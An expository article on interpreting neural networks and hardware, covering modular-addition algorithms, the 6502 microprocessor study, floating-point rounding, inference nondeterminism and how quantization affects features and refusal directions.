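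The exact theorem splits one modular sum into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13 and the factors have no common divisor above 1, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify any number from 0 to 90. For example, to compute 50 + 51 mod 91, we first divide each number by 7, which leaves remainders of 1 and 2, and these add to 3. Dividing each by 13 leaves 11 and 12, which add to 23, and 23 leaves 10 when divided by 13. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10, which matches 101 − 91. (The main text of the paper misprints 13 as 3 in its version of this example.) Numbers that leave the same remainder form a *coset*, so the method finds where two cosets meet.

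This cannot work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset* as a run of neighbours on one of the network's circles. On the circle of frequency 17, adding 7 moves a number 1/59 of a turn, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The nearest neighbours of 12 are 5 and 19, followed by 57 and 26. A neuron tuned to 12 on this circle responds strongly to all of them, roughly as if it were detecting numbers with the same remainder as 12 after division by 7. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the network finds the answer by adding up the evidence from all the frequencies.

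The number of frequencies needed is O(log n), which means that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues prove that m randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm over every rival, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The highest possible score is m. To get a lead of a tenth of that score with probability 0.9, the formula gives 5 frequencies when n = 59 and only 11 when n = 59,000. The number of frequencies in trained networks also closely followed a logarithmic curve as n increased.

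The experiments covered transformers with one to four layers, with constant or ordinary attention, and multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of artificial neurons without attention. In all of them, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b described the first-layer neurons well. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy over a wide range of training settings, although later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. With n = 66, whose factors include 2, 3 and 11, every architecture tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. A perceptron with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns every available frequency, 29 of them for n = 59, but adding either embeddings or layers reduces the number to a handful, for reasons that remain unexplained.

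The theorem linking neurons to approximate cosets is weaker evidence than these experiments because it defines approximate cosets so loosely. A run of neighbours may extend up to n steps in each direction and include every number. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-like response satisfies the theorem. The substantive finding is that neurons respond this way in so many kinds of network.

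The approximate theorem describes how the networks add, which puts it at Marr's algorithmic level, although it is less detailed than the clock or the pizza. McCracken and colleagues call the shared solution "computational-level" in Marr's sense, but they also compare it to breadth-first search, which programmers can write in different ways but which is still an algorithm for exploring a network of links.

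Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm depends on what needs explaining. Their shared description helps to explain why a few frequencies are enough, but it does not predict that a pizza on one circle will be much less reliable on 21 + 50 than on 5 + 7. Marr distinguished algorithms by their errors, and by that standard the clock and the pizza are different algorithms.

### Whether the clock exists

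In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much of the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further, claiming that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock and examined the inputs to its first-layer neurons, grouping the neurons by frequency. The points for all the pairs lay on nearly the same flat disc as in the pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results for both kinds of attention.

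In their appendices, they show that the two kinds of network still differ, and they call the difference "very strong" on the measure of how similarly scores respond to the two embeddings. Nanda's network does not look like a pure pizza either. Nanda and colleagues found that cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in certain combinations of neurons. In a pure pizza the figure would be about 81 per cent, because the strength of the signal varies with a − b.

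The formula for a typical first-layer neuron helps to reconcile these findings. Such a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where the *phases* φ and φ′ determine which values of a and b excite it most. This sum equals

2 cos((w(a + b) + φ + φ′)/2) × cos((w(a − b) + φ − φ′)/2).

In the pizza, φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, so the last factor is always cos(w(a − b)/2) and all the neurons on that circle have outputs near zero for the same pairs. If the gap between the phases varies from neuron to neuron, different neurons have outputs near zero for different pairs, and the dependence on a − b can average out. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of such neurons, with independent random phases, gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added.

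That network's scores, like a clock's, would hardly depend on a − b, even though no part of it multiplies the two embeddings together. Clock-like scores therefore don't prove that a network uses a clock's mechanism. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that networks with ordinary attention vary widely between the two extremes, and equal and unequal phases can account for much of that range. Their evidence that such networks rarely add angles by attention alone is fairly strong. Their conclusion that all the networks run the same algorithm depends on describing each one as a way to get from two angles to their sum. Any network that adds correctly from circular embeddings fits that description, so the description leaves out the steps on which the networks might differ.

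Networks with a quite different design also use the trigonometric method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### When more than one explanation fits

The dispute over the clock is about which explanation fits, but another objection is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking for "first without second" and "second without first" and answering 1 if either holds.

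The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of it that still computed XOR perfectly when they deleted everything else. Interpreting each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and used activation patching to test ways of mapping them onto the network. They found 159 maps that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of maps rose from 8 to 3,700.

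These totals overstate the problem for anyone who cares only about the algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a rival explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so researchers have little behaviour to check an explanation against. Networks trained on more logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, up to about four gates. Modular addition with n = 59 has 3,481 input pairs, and the network scores every candidate answer for each pair. This was enough for Zhong and colleagues to distinguish two formulas that give the same answers. Even so, two different algorithms passed the same intervention test on one XOR network, so passing that test does not show that an explanation is unique.

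The problem is much worse if the abstraction map can take any form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, a language model with random weights passed the intervention test perfectly on a language task it could not do. The map did the computation, as in the recoded circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe.

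Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which read a variable as a weighted sum of activations. In modular addition, no weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) equals cos(w(a + b)) for all inputs. So when Nanda and colleagues found a weighted sum of neuron activations that closely tracked cos(w(a + b)), they could conclude that the network had combined the two inputs. A map that could multiply might have produced the same result from the embeddings alone, before the network had done any adding.

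Even when a linear map would reveal an algorithm, researchers can miss it by choosing the wrong map. Networks trained to multiply mod a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which researchers placed the numbers on the circle. Mod 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 6 by 4 therefore means adding their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹ and the answer is 3, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. With the numbers arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding angles.

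Restricting the map therefore makes a successful test informative, but it does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues used only maps that divided up the activation values of small groups of neurons, and thousands still passed. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments. They suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify anything it leaves out, as full causal abstraction does. They also consider giving up on uniqueness, since physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. That is reasonable when two explanations make the same predictions. But the clock and the pizza predict different scores, so researchers who want to know when a network will fail still have to choose between them.

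Researchers can state all the proposed algorithms for modular addition without mentioning a chip, and none of them studied a chip to find one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues discuss GPUs only as a way to speed up their analysis. But they all had to examine the network's weights or activations, because a clock network and a pizza network can give the same answer to every sum. The formulas' predictions should hold on any chip that does the network's arithmetic accurately enough. The researchers did not test this by changing the chip, but relied on digital hardware to reproduce the same calculation.

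## The 6502 microprocessor: a chip designed so that software can ignore its physics

The explanation of modular addition could leave out the chip because engineers design digital chips to give the same results whatever their exact voltages and delays. They do this by restoring voltages to 0 or 1 and sampling them by a clock, a practice called the *digital abstraction*. The MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, is a good example. In a well-known experiment, two researchers had complete records of its activity, but standard methods from neuroscience still failed to explain how it worked.

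### Restoring the voltage

A circuit can represent a quantity, such as the brightness of a point in a picture, directly as a voltage. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of lecture notes, explains why this fails in large systems. Every component adds a small error because of manufacturing differences, heat or interference. If a voltage should be 0.50 V but is 0.51 V, the next component cannot correct it, because 0.51 V is the right voltage for a slightly brighter point. The errors accumulate, so if each of 50 components adds 0.01 V, the final voltage is wrong by 0.5 V.

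A digital circuit uses a low range of voltages for 0 and a high range for 1, with a gap between them. Designers set stricter voltage limits for the output of a logic gate (a small circuit that performs a step such as AND) than for the input of the next gate. The difference between the two limits is the *noise margin*. The table gives the standard figures for TTL, a long-established family of logic chips, from Fiveable's study guide *noise margin*.

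| Bit | Voltage a gate sends | Voltage the next gate accepts | Noise margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most 0.4 V | At most 0.8 V | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 V |
| 1 | At least 2.4 V | At least 2.0 V | 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 V |

SparkFun's *Logic Levels* gives 2.7 V as the lowest output for a 1, which would raise that margin to 0.7 V.

Suppose a gate sends a 0 at 0.4 V and interference adds 0.3 V on the way. The next gate receives 0.7 V, which still counts as 0. If its function is to pass the bit on, it sends a new 0 at no more than 0.4 V, which removes the extra 0.3 V. A bit could pass through a thousand such gates, with up to 0.4 V of disturbance before each one, and still arrive intact. Resistors and capacitors alone can't restore the signal this way. The gate needs a component such as a transistor to turn a small change of input within the gap into a larger change of output.

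In terms of causal abstraction, the map sends input voltages of 0.8 V or less to the bit 0 and those of 2.0 V or more to the bit 1, but assigns no bit to voltages in between. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a component may treat such a voltage as either bit, and may treat the same voltage differently at different times.

### Waiting for the clock

Every wire that changes from 0 to 1 has to cross the gap. Signals also take different routes through a circuit and arrive at different times, so the output can be wrong until they have all settled. Designers therefore specify a *propagation delay* for each gate, an upper limit on the time between valid inputs and a valid output. The limit for a whole circuit is the sum of the delays along its slowest route.

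For example, if the slowest route through an adder has ten gates, and each gate settles within 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the answer is ready within 100 nanoseconds. Memory cells store the answer when a clock signal ticks. If the clock ticks every 120 nanoseconds, the cells store only settled values. One copy of the chip may settle in 60 nanoseconds and another in 95, but both store the same bits, so an explanation of the adder can leave out the delays. If the clock ticks every 80 nanoseconds instead, the first copy still works, but the second may store a wrong answer. To predict the error, a researcher would need to know which copy was running.

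Software can ignore a digital chip's physics only while engineers follow the chip's design rules, which they do not always do. The NASA Office of Logic Design describes a radiation-hardened chip whose clock input needs 70 per cent of a 5 V supply, or 3.5 V, to register a 1. Many modern chips output at most 3.3 V. Connecting the two gives a noise margin of −0.2 V, so a 1 can fall into the gap between valid 0s and 1s even without interference. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, discussed later, depends on using a digital chip outside its design rules.

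### Recording a chip as if it were a brain

The 6502 and a close variant, the 6507, powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of the 6502 as a model organism to test whether popular methods of analysing brain data would reveal how the chip works.

Engineers already know how the 6502 works. The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. One instruction might add two numbers held in *registers*, small stores inside the processor. The circuit that adds them is built from one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would lead towards this hierarchy.

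The "behaviours" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation ran each one for ten seconds of game time from start-up, with nobody playing. It generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire, and neuroscientists have no comparable data for a brain.

In a lesion study, neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do when the region is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent on the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that stopped all three games when forced on, 200 that stopped two and 186 that stopped only one. The other 1,565 made no difference. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors they give for the chip.) The 186 belong to circuits with simple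 general functions, such as adders, so it would be wrong to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Testing a different set of games would probably have singled out different transistors.

Tuning curves were just as misleading. A tuning curve shows how often a neuron fires for each value of something the animal sees, such as the brightness of a light. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing, and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn in Space Invaders. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness, but none of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspected that the transistors were responding to differences between stages of the game.

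They also looked for correlations in a sample of 64 transistors. Most pairs showed little or none, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly to predict how many would fire together. Recordings from real neurons show both of these features. The average activity of whole areas of the chip also had rhythms like those of brain tissue, although on the chip they are by-products of the computation.

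Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another, did somewhat better. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

The last method, dimensionality reduction, summarises many signals by a few patterns. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory. These are important features of the chip, but they do not explain how it decodes an instruction or adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already knew what the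 25 signals did, which a neuroscientist would not know about a brain.

### Why complete data were not enough

The simulation left out the chip's physics, so the physics can't explain this failure. It recorded each transistor as on or off and ran on an ordinary computer at about 1,000 clock cycles per second, roughly a thousandth of the original chip's speed. The games still ran correctly, as the digital abstraction implies they should. Even with every state available, these methods failed to explain the 6502 because none of them produced a short description of it.

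*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. Jonas and Kording similarly say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. A one-bit adder has three inputs (two bits to add and a carry) and two outputs. One output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and the other is 1 when at least two are. A tuning curve for pixel brightness would not suggest this concept, but a researcher who already has it can test whether a group of transistors is an adder by setting its inputs to all eight combinations and checking the outputs.

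The implementation is still relevant, since the simulation came from the chip's physical layout. The original paper designs are long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman removed the casing of several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and traced the shapes in each layer. They converted the tracings into a network of wires and transistors. *Visualizing a classic CPU in action* reports that the model was correct as soon as the tracing was finished. According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502*, their project, Visual6502, then used this material to analyse the chip's instruction decoder and the timing of its data paths, and named and tabulated all 256 of its instruction codes.

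The same wiring was therefore very informative to people who knew how engineers build processors. *Where are the cores in this thing?* argues that researchers can work out an electronic circuit from its wiring and voltage measurements because it is made of familiar parts that follow a few principles, whereas they can do this for only a few simple operations in neural circuits. For the 6502, then, researchers can state the algorithm without mentioning transistors, and its predictions hold in a simulation as well as in silicon, but they may still need to study the hardware to find the algorithm.

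### Objections and caveats

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. Neurons are analogue, noisy and of hundreds of types, while the simulated chip is deterministic and has one type of transistor. But they argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, so a method that fails on it deserves suspicion. This argument is persuasive for methods meant to work on any complex system, but weaker for methods that rely on a feature of brains that the chip lacks, such as groups of neighbouring neurons with similar functions. Jonas and Kording doubt, however, that brains are as orderly as those methods require.

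They also concede that start-up sequences of games were a poor choice of behaviour, because each one uses many parts of the processor at once. The lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses the study to question whether examining the processor is the best way to infer the processes behind behaviour, since even intervening on the chip did not explain how it worked. However, the interventions were crude. Forcing a transistor on for a whole run tests whether the game needs it to switch, but does not test a particular algorithm, as activation patching does.

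Another difficulty is that Jonas and Kording judged their results against a textbook account and did not measure how much the methods had explained. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds by proposing that a successful explanation should summarize the computation accurately and concisely. A full list of the chip's transistors is accurate but far from concise. It is unknown whether a much shorter summary of a brain exists. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that engineers can describe a chip module by module because it has a hierarchical structure, and nobody knows whether the brain has one.

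### Later attempts

Kording returned to the chip with a better method for finding causal links. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) identified causal links by briefly disturbing one transistor at a time and recording which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of the simulation, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had a causal link. Wang and Kording then trained a transformer to recognise such links from undisturbed activity, using half of the chip's transistors, and tested it on the other half. In Donkey Kong, the transformer averaged 0.48 on a measure where a perfect ranking of the pairs scores 1, while correlation, Granger causality and two other standard methods scored 0.13 or less. It did about as well on the other two games without further training.

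Their experiment also showed that a wiring diagram is not enough to tell which transistors affect others at a given moment. Disturbing one transistor at a certain moment changed no others, despite its connections. Disturbing another at that moment changed a large part of the chip, but disturbing it earlier changed few or no transistors. However, the method has to learn from many known causal links in the same kind of system, and it produces a list of linked pairs, so a researcher would still have to work out which of them form an adder.

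Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, started with explanations of the chip that were already known to be right. They mapped a transistor-level simulation of the 6502 by hand to its logic gates and to its instructions. They then used correct and deliberately faulty explanations of the 6502 and other systems to compare more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Only scores based on causal abstraction reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the faulty ones, and only if the researchers also disturbed the parts that an explanation leaves out.

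The one-bit adder shows why that condition matters. If an explanation of its first output includes the two bits being added but leaves out the carry, it will pass every test in which the carry is 0. Setting the carry to 1 reverses the output and exposes the mistake. For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to detect a faulty explanation, though rare errors took more. Méloux and colleagues stress that their score evaluates an explanation and map that someone has already proposed. It could have confirmed that the 6502 contains adders, but it would not have given Jonas and Kording the idea of looking for them.

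## Rounding error: when digital hardware changes what a network computes

Thanks to the digital abstraction, a GPU that repeats an addition gets the same bits every time, but those bits are only an approximation. A network's equations describe real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A chip can store only a few, so it rounds the result of almost every step. The errors are usually too small to matter, but in some cases they change a network's answer. OpenAI once trained a network in which rounding did part of the computation.

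### Floating-point numbers

Most networks store their numbers in *floating-point* form, the computer's version of scientific notation. In this form, 3,450 is 3.45 × 10³, where 3.45 is the fraction and 3 is the exponent. The exponent lets a few digits cover both very large and very small numbers. But with only three digits in the fraction, the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250. Chips use binary digits (bits) instead of decimal ones. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23 bits for the fraction, FP16 has 10, and BF16, a common choice for running language models, has 7.

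Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In Python's 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so 10²⁰ + 0.1 rounds back to 10²⁰.

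Very small numbers cause a different problem, called *underflow*. The smallest ordinary positive number in FP32, m, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The gap between m and zero is about 8 million times as wide as the gap between m and the next number up. Chips can fill the lower gap with *denormal* numbers, but some software switches these off, and any result between −m and m then becomes zero. For example, the exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. Starting with the first two numbers gives 0.9m, which becomes zero, so the total is m. Starting with the last two gives −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5m.

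### A linear network that was not linear

A layer of a network is *linear* if its output for the sum of two inputs is always the sum of its outputs for each of them. Networks normally apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without it, any stack of linear layers is equivalent, in exact arithmetic, to a single layer, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6.

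OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a stack of three linear layers that broke this rule. The network classified images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. After the first layer, the program divided every value by 2¹²⁵. A value of 0.5 then became exactly m, and anything closer to zero became zero, because the software library TensorFlow had denormals switched off. Suppose two inputs each give a neuron the value 0.4, and together give it 0.8. After the division, each input alone produces zero but the two together produce a number above m, which no linear layer can do.

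Backpropagation, the usual training method, could not exploit the effect because it uses the network's equations to calculate how each weight affects the error, and those equations leave out rounding. OpenAI therefore used *evolution strategies*, which try random changes to the weights, run the network with each change and move the weights in the direction that gave better results. This method can exploit rounding because it relies on the outputs the computer actually produces.

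With backpropagation, the network classified 94 per cent of the training images and 92 per cent of the test images correctly. With evolution strategies and very small activations, it scored over 99 per cent on the training images and 96.7 per cent on the test images. OpenAI attributes the improvement to underflow. The post does not report running the evolved weights with denormals switched on to see whether accuracy fell, which would be the most direct test. But underflow is the most likely explanation, because evolution strategies are usually worse than backpropagation at fitting training data.

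A researcher who had only the equations would merge the three layers into one and make wrong predictions. Knowing the weights would not be enough either, because the same weights compute a different function on a system that keeps denormals. A correct explanation has to include the arithmetic rule that values smaller than m become zero. It can leave out the chip's voltages and transistors, since anyone who followed the same rounding rules with pencil and paper would get the same outputs.

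OpenAI had to shrink the activations enormously to produce this effect. In ordinary networks, the order of addition causes more trouble.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model writes one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but it often gets different ones.

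The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives identical bits each time, and a language model answering a prompt normally performs no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues against the common explanation that results vary between runs because the GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the sums.

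According to the post, the main cause is how busy the server is. A server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*. Each core can work out whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each long sum between cores and combines the partial results at the end. The size of the batch changes the order of addition, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

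To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

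The company then rewrote the *kernels*, the small GPU programs for operations such as matrix multiplication, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers became identical, but the system ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work to offer repeatable answers.

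Rounding differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers from the model and another adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers were. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems with two programs that rounded differently, the model's performance collapsed partway through. The model trained smoothly when the two programs produced identical bits, and a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

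### The effect on reasoning scores

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much these differences affect test scores. They ran four models on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

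| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. On MATH500, over 90 per cent of the first model's answers differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32, yet its BF16 accuracy varied by only about one point. On AIME'24, the length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens in BF16. An explanation of how the model usually solves such problems may therefore be correct for every set-up without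 letting us predict what the model will write on any one of them.

Small rounding errors can change a model's output because two tokens can be almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another set-up, it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. Nothing keeps the two leading tokens apart in the way that a logic gate's noise margin keeps 0 and 1 apart. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and a long chain of reasoning has many points where this can happen.

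Running a model in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore wrote LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged, and memory use was 34 per cent lower than with full FP32.

Yuan and colleagues disagree with Thinking Machines Lab about one part of the mechanism. They attribute the changing order of sums to the scheduling of parallel threads, a claim that Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes. The experiment does not settle the matter, because it compares twelve different set-ups rather than repeated runs of the same one. The repeated matrix multiplications are more direct evidence, and they support Thinking Machines Lab's view.

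### Whether explanations survive quantization

Engineers often *quantize* a network, which means they reduce the precision of its weights to save memory. Interpretability researchers usually study the full-precision version, so their findings may not apply to the quantized version that people use.

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With 4 bits, if the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the spacing is 0.10, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.30 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. With 8 bits, the spacing is about 0.0055, and the same weights become about 0.342 and 0.039. Unlike changing the order of addition, rounding changes the stored weights, so strictly speaking it changes the network and not the hardware. But engineers do it to suit the hardware, and it is a way to test whether an explanation depends on exact numbers.

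Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, studied how rounding a language model's weights affects its *features*, patterns of activation that researchers associate with particular concepts. Duan took several thousand features from each of two language models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features. Duan kept the autoencoder fixed and compared each feature's activity on the same text before and after rounding. A feature "survived" if the correlation between the two was above 0.9. The last column gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

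| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than before, although nearly a fifth of its features no longer met the standard. An engineer who checked only the model's predictions would not notice the change in its features. Features with strong peak activations were much more likely to still meet the standard. At 6 bits, 92 per cent of the strongest quarter of Gemma's features did so, compared with 5 per cent of the weakest quarter.

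The survival rates depend heavily on the cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, the rate is 80 per cent with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44 per cent with 0.95. Most features that failed at 6 bits were blurred, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. Duan measured only correlation, not whether a blurred feature still has the same effect on the model's output.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, ran a causal test on facts that Llama-3.1-8B recalled at full precision but not at 4 bits. They copied activations from the full-precision model into the 4-bit model at the last token of the fact's subject. Doing this in the early layers did much to restore the right answer, so the later steps of the computation must still have worked. The 4-bit model also depended on the same tokens and layers as the original. At 2 bits, the same copying did not help, and the model's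 most active 1 per cent of neurons had an overlap of only about 0.1 with those of the full-precision model. An explanation of how the original recalls facts would therefore apply approximately to the 4-bit model but fail for the 2-bit one.

This result may differ from Duan's finding that only 12 per cent of Gemma's features survived at 4 bits because Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ, a quantization method that controls errors more carefully. They also looked at the main directions in the activations, which can persist while weaker features blur. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, likewise found no drastic changes at 4 or 8 bits when they compared neurons. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. It proposes that single features remain usable after blurring while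 combinations of them fail, which could also reconcile such results. Nobody has yet tested this proposal inside the models.

Some explanations concern a single direction in the activations. Researchers can find a "refusal direction", for example, by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They often compare the directions from two versions of a model by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that even two samples from one unchanged model give slightly different directions, with an expected similarity of about

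1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of activations, and ρ is the distance between the two averages relative to the spread within each group. The prompts of each kind are split into two halves for the comparison. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with n = 89, d = 1,536 and ρ = 61.3, the formula gives 0.982. A similarity of 0.98 between a model and its quantized copy would therefore not be evidence that the direction had moved.

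At 8 bits, Varshney measured a similarity of 0.9999 and detected no rotation in the direction. At 4 bits the similarity was 0.9647, an angle of about 15 degrees. Directions computed from two halves of the 4-bit model's data had an average similarity of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, so the direction had rotated by more than sampling error explains.

A rotation of this size may not matter in practice. Researchers can *steer* a model by adding a direction to its activations, which changes its behaviour. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports similarities of 0.945 to 0.990 between steering directions at full precision and in the 4-bit format NF4. In *One Vector or Many?* (2026), NF4 moved average activations by 7 to 11 per cent, but steering methods fitted at full precision still reduced toxic output. Behaviour can also change when internal measurements look stable. Varshney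 cites a study by Sahil Kadadekar in which models' refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points at 4 bits while output quality held up.

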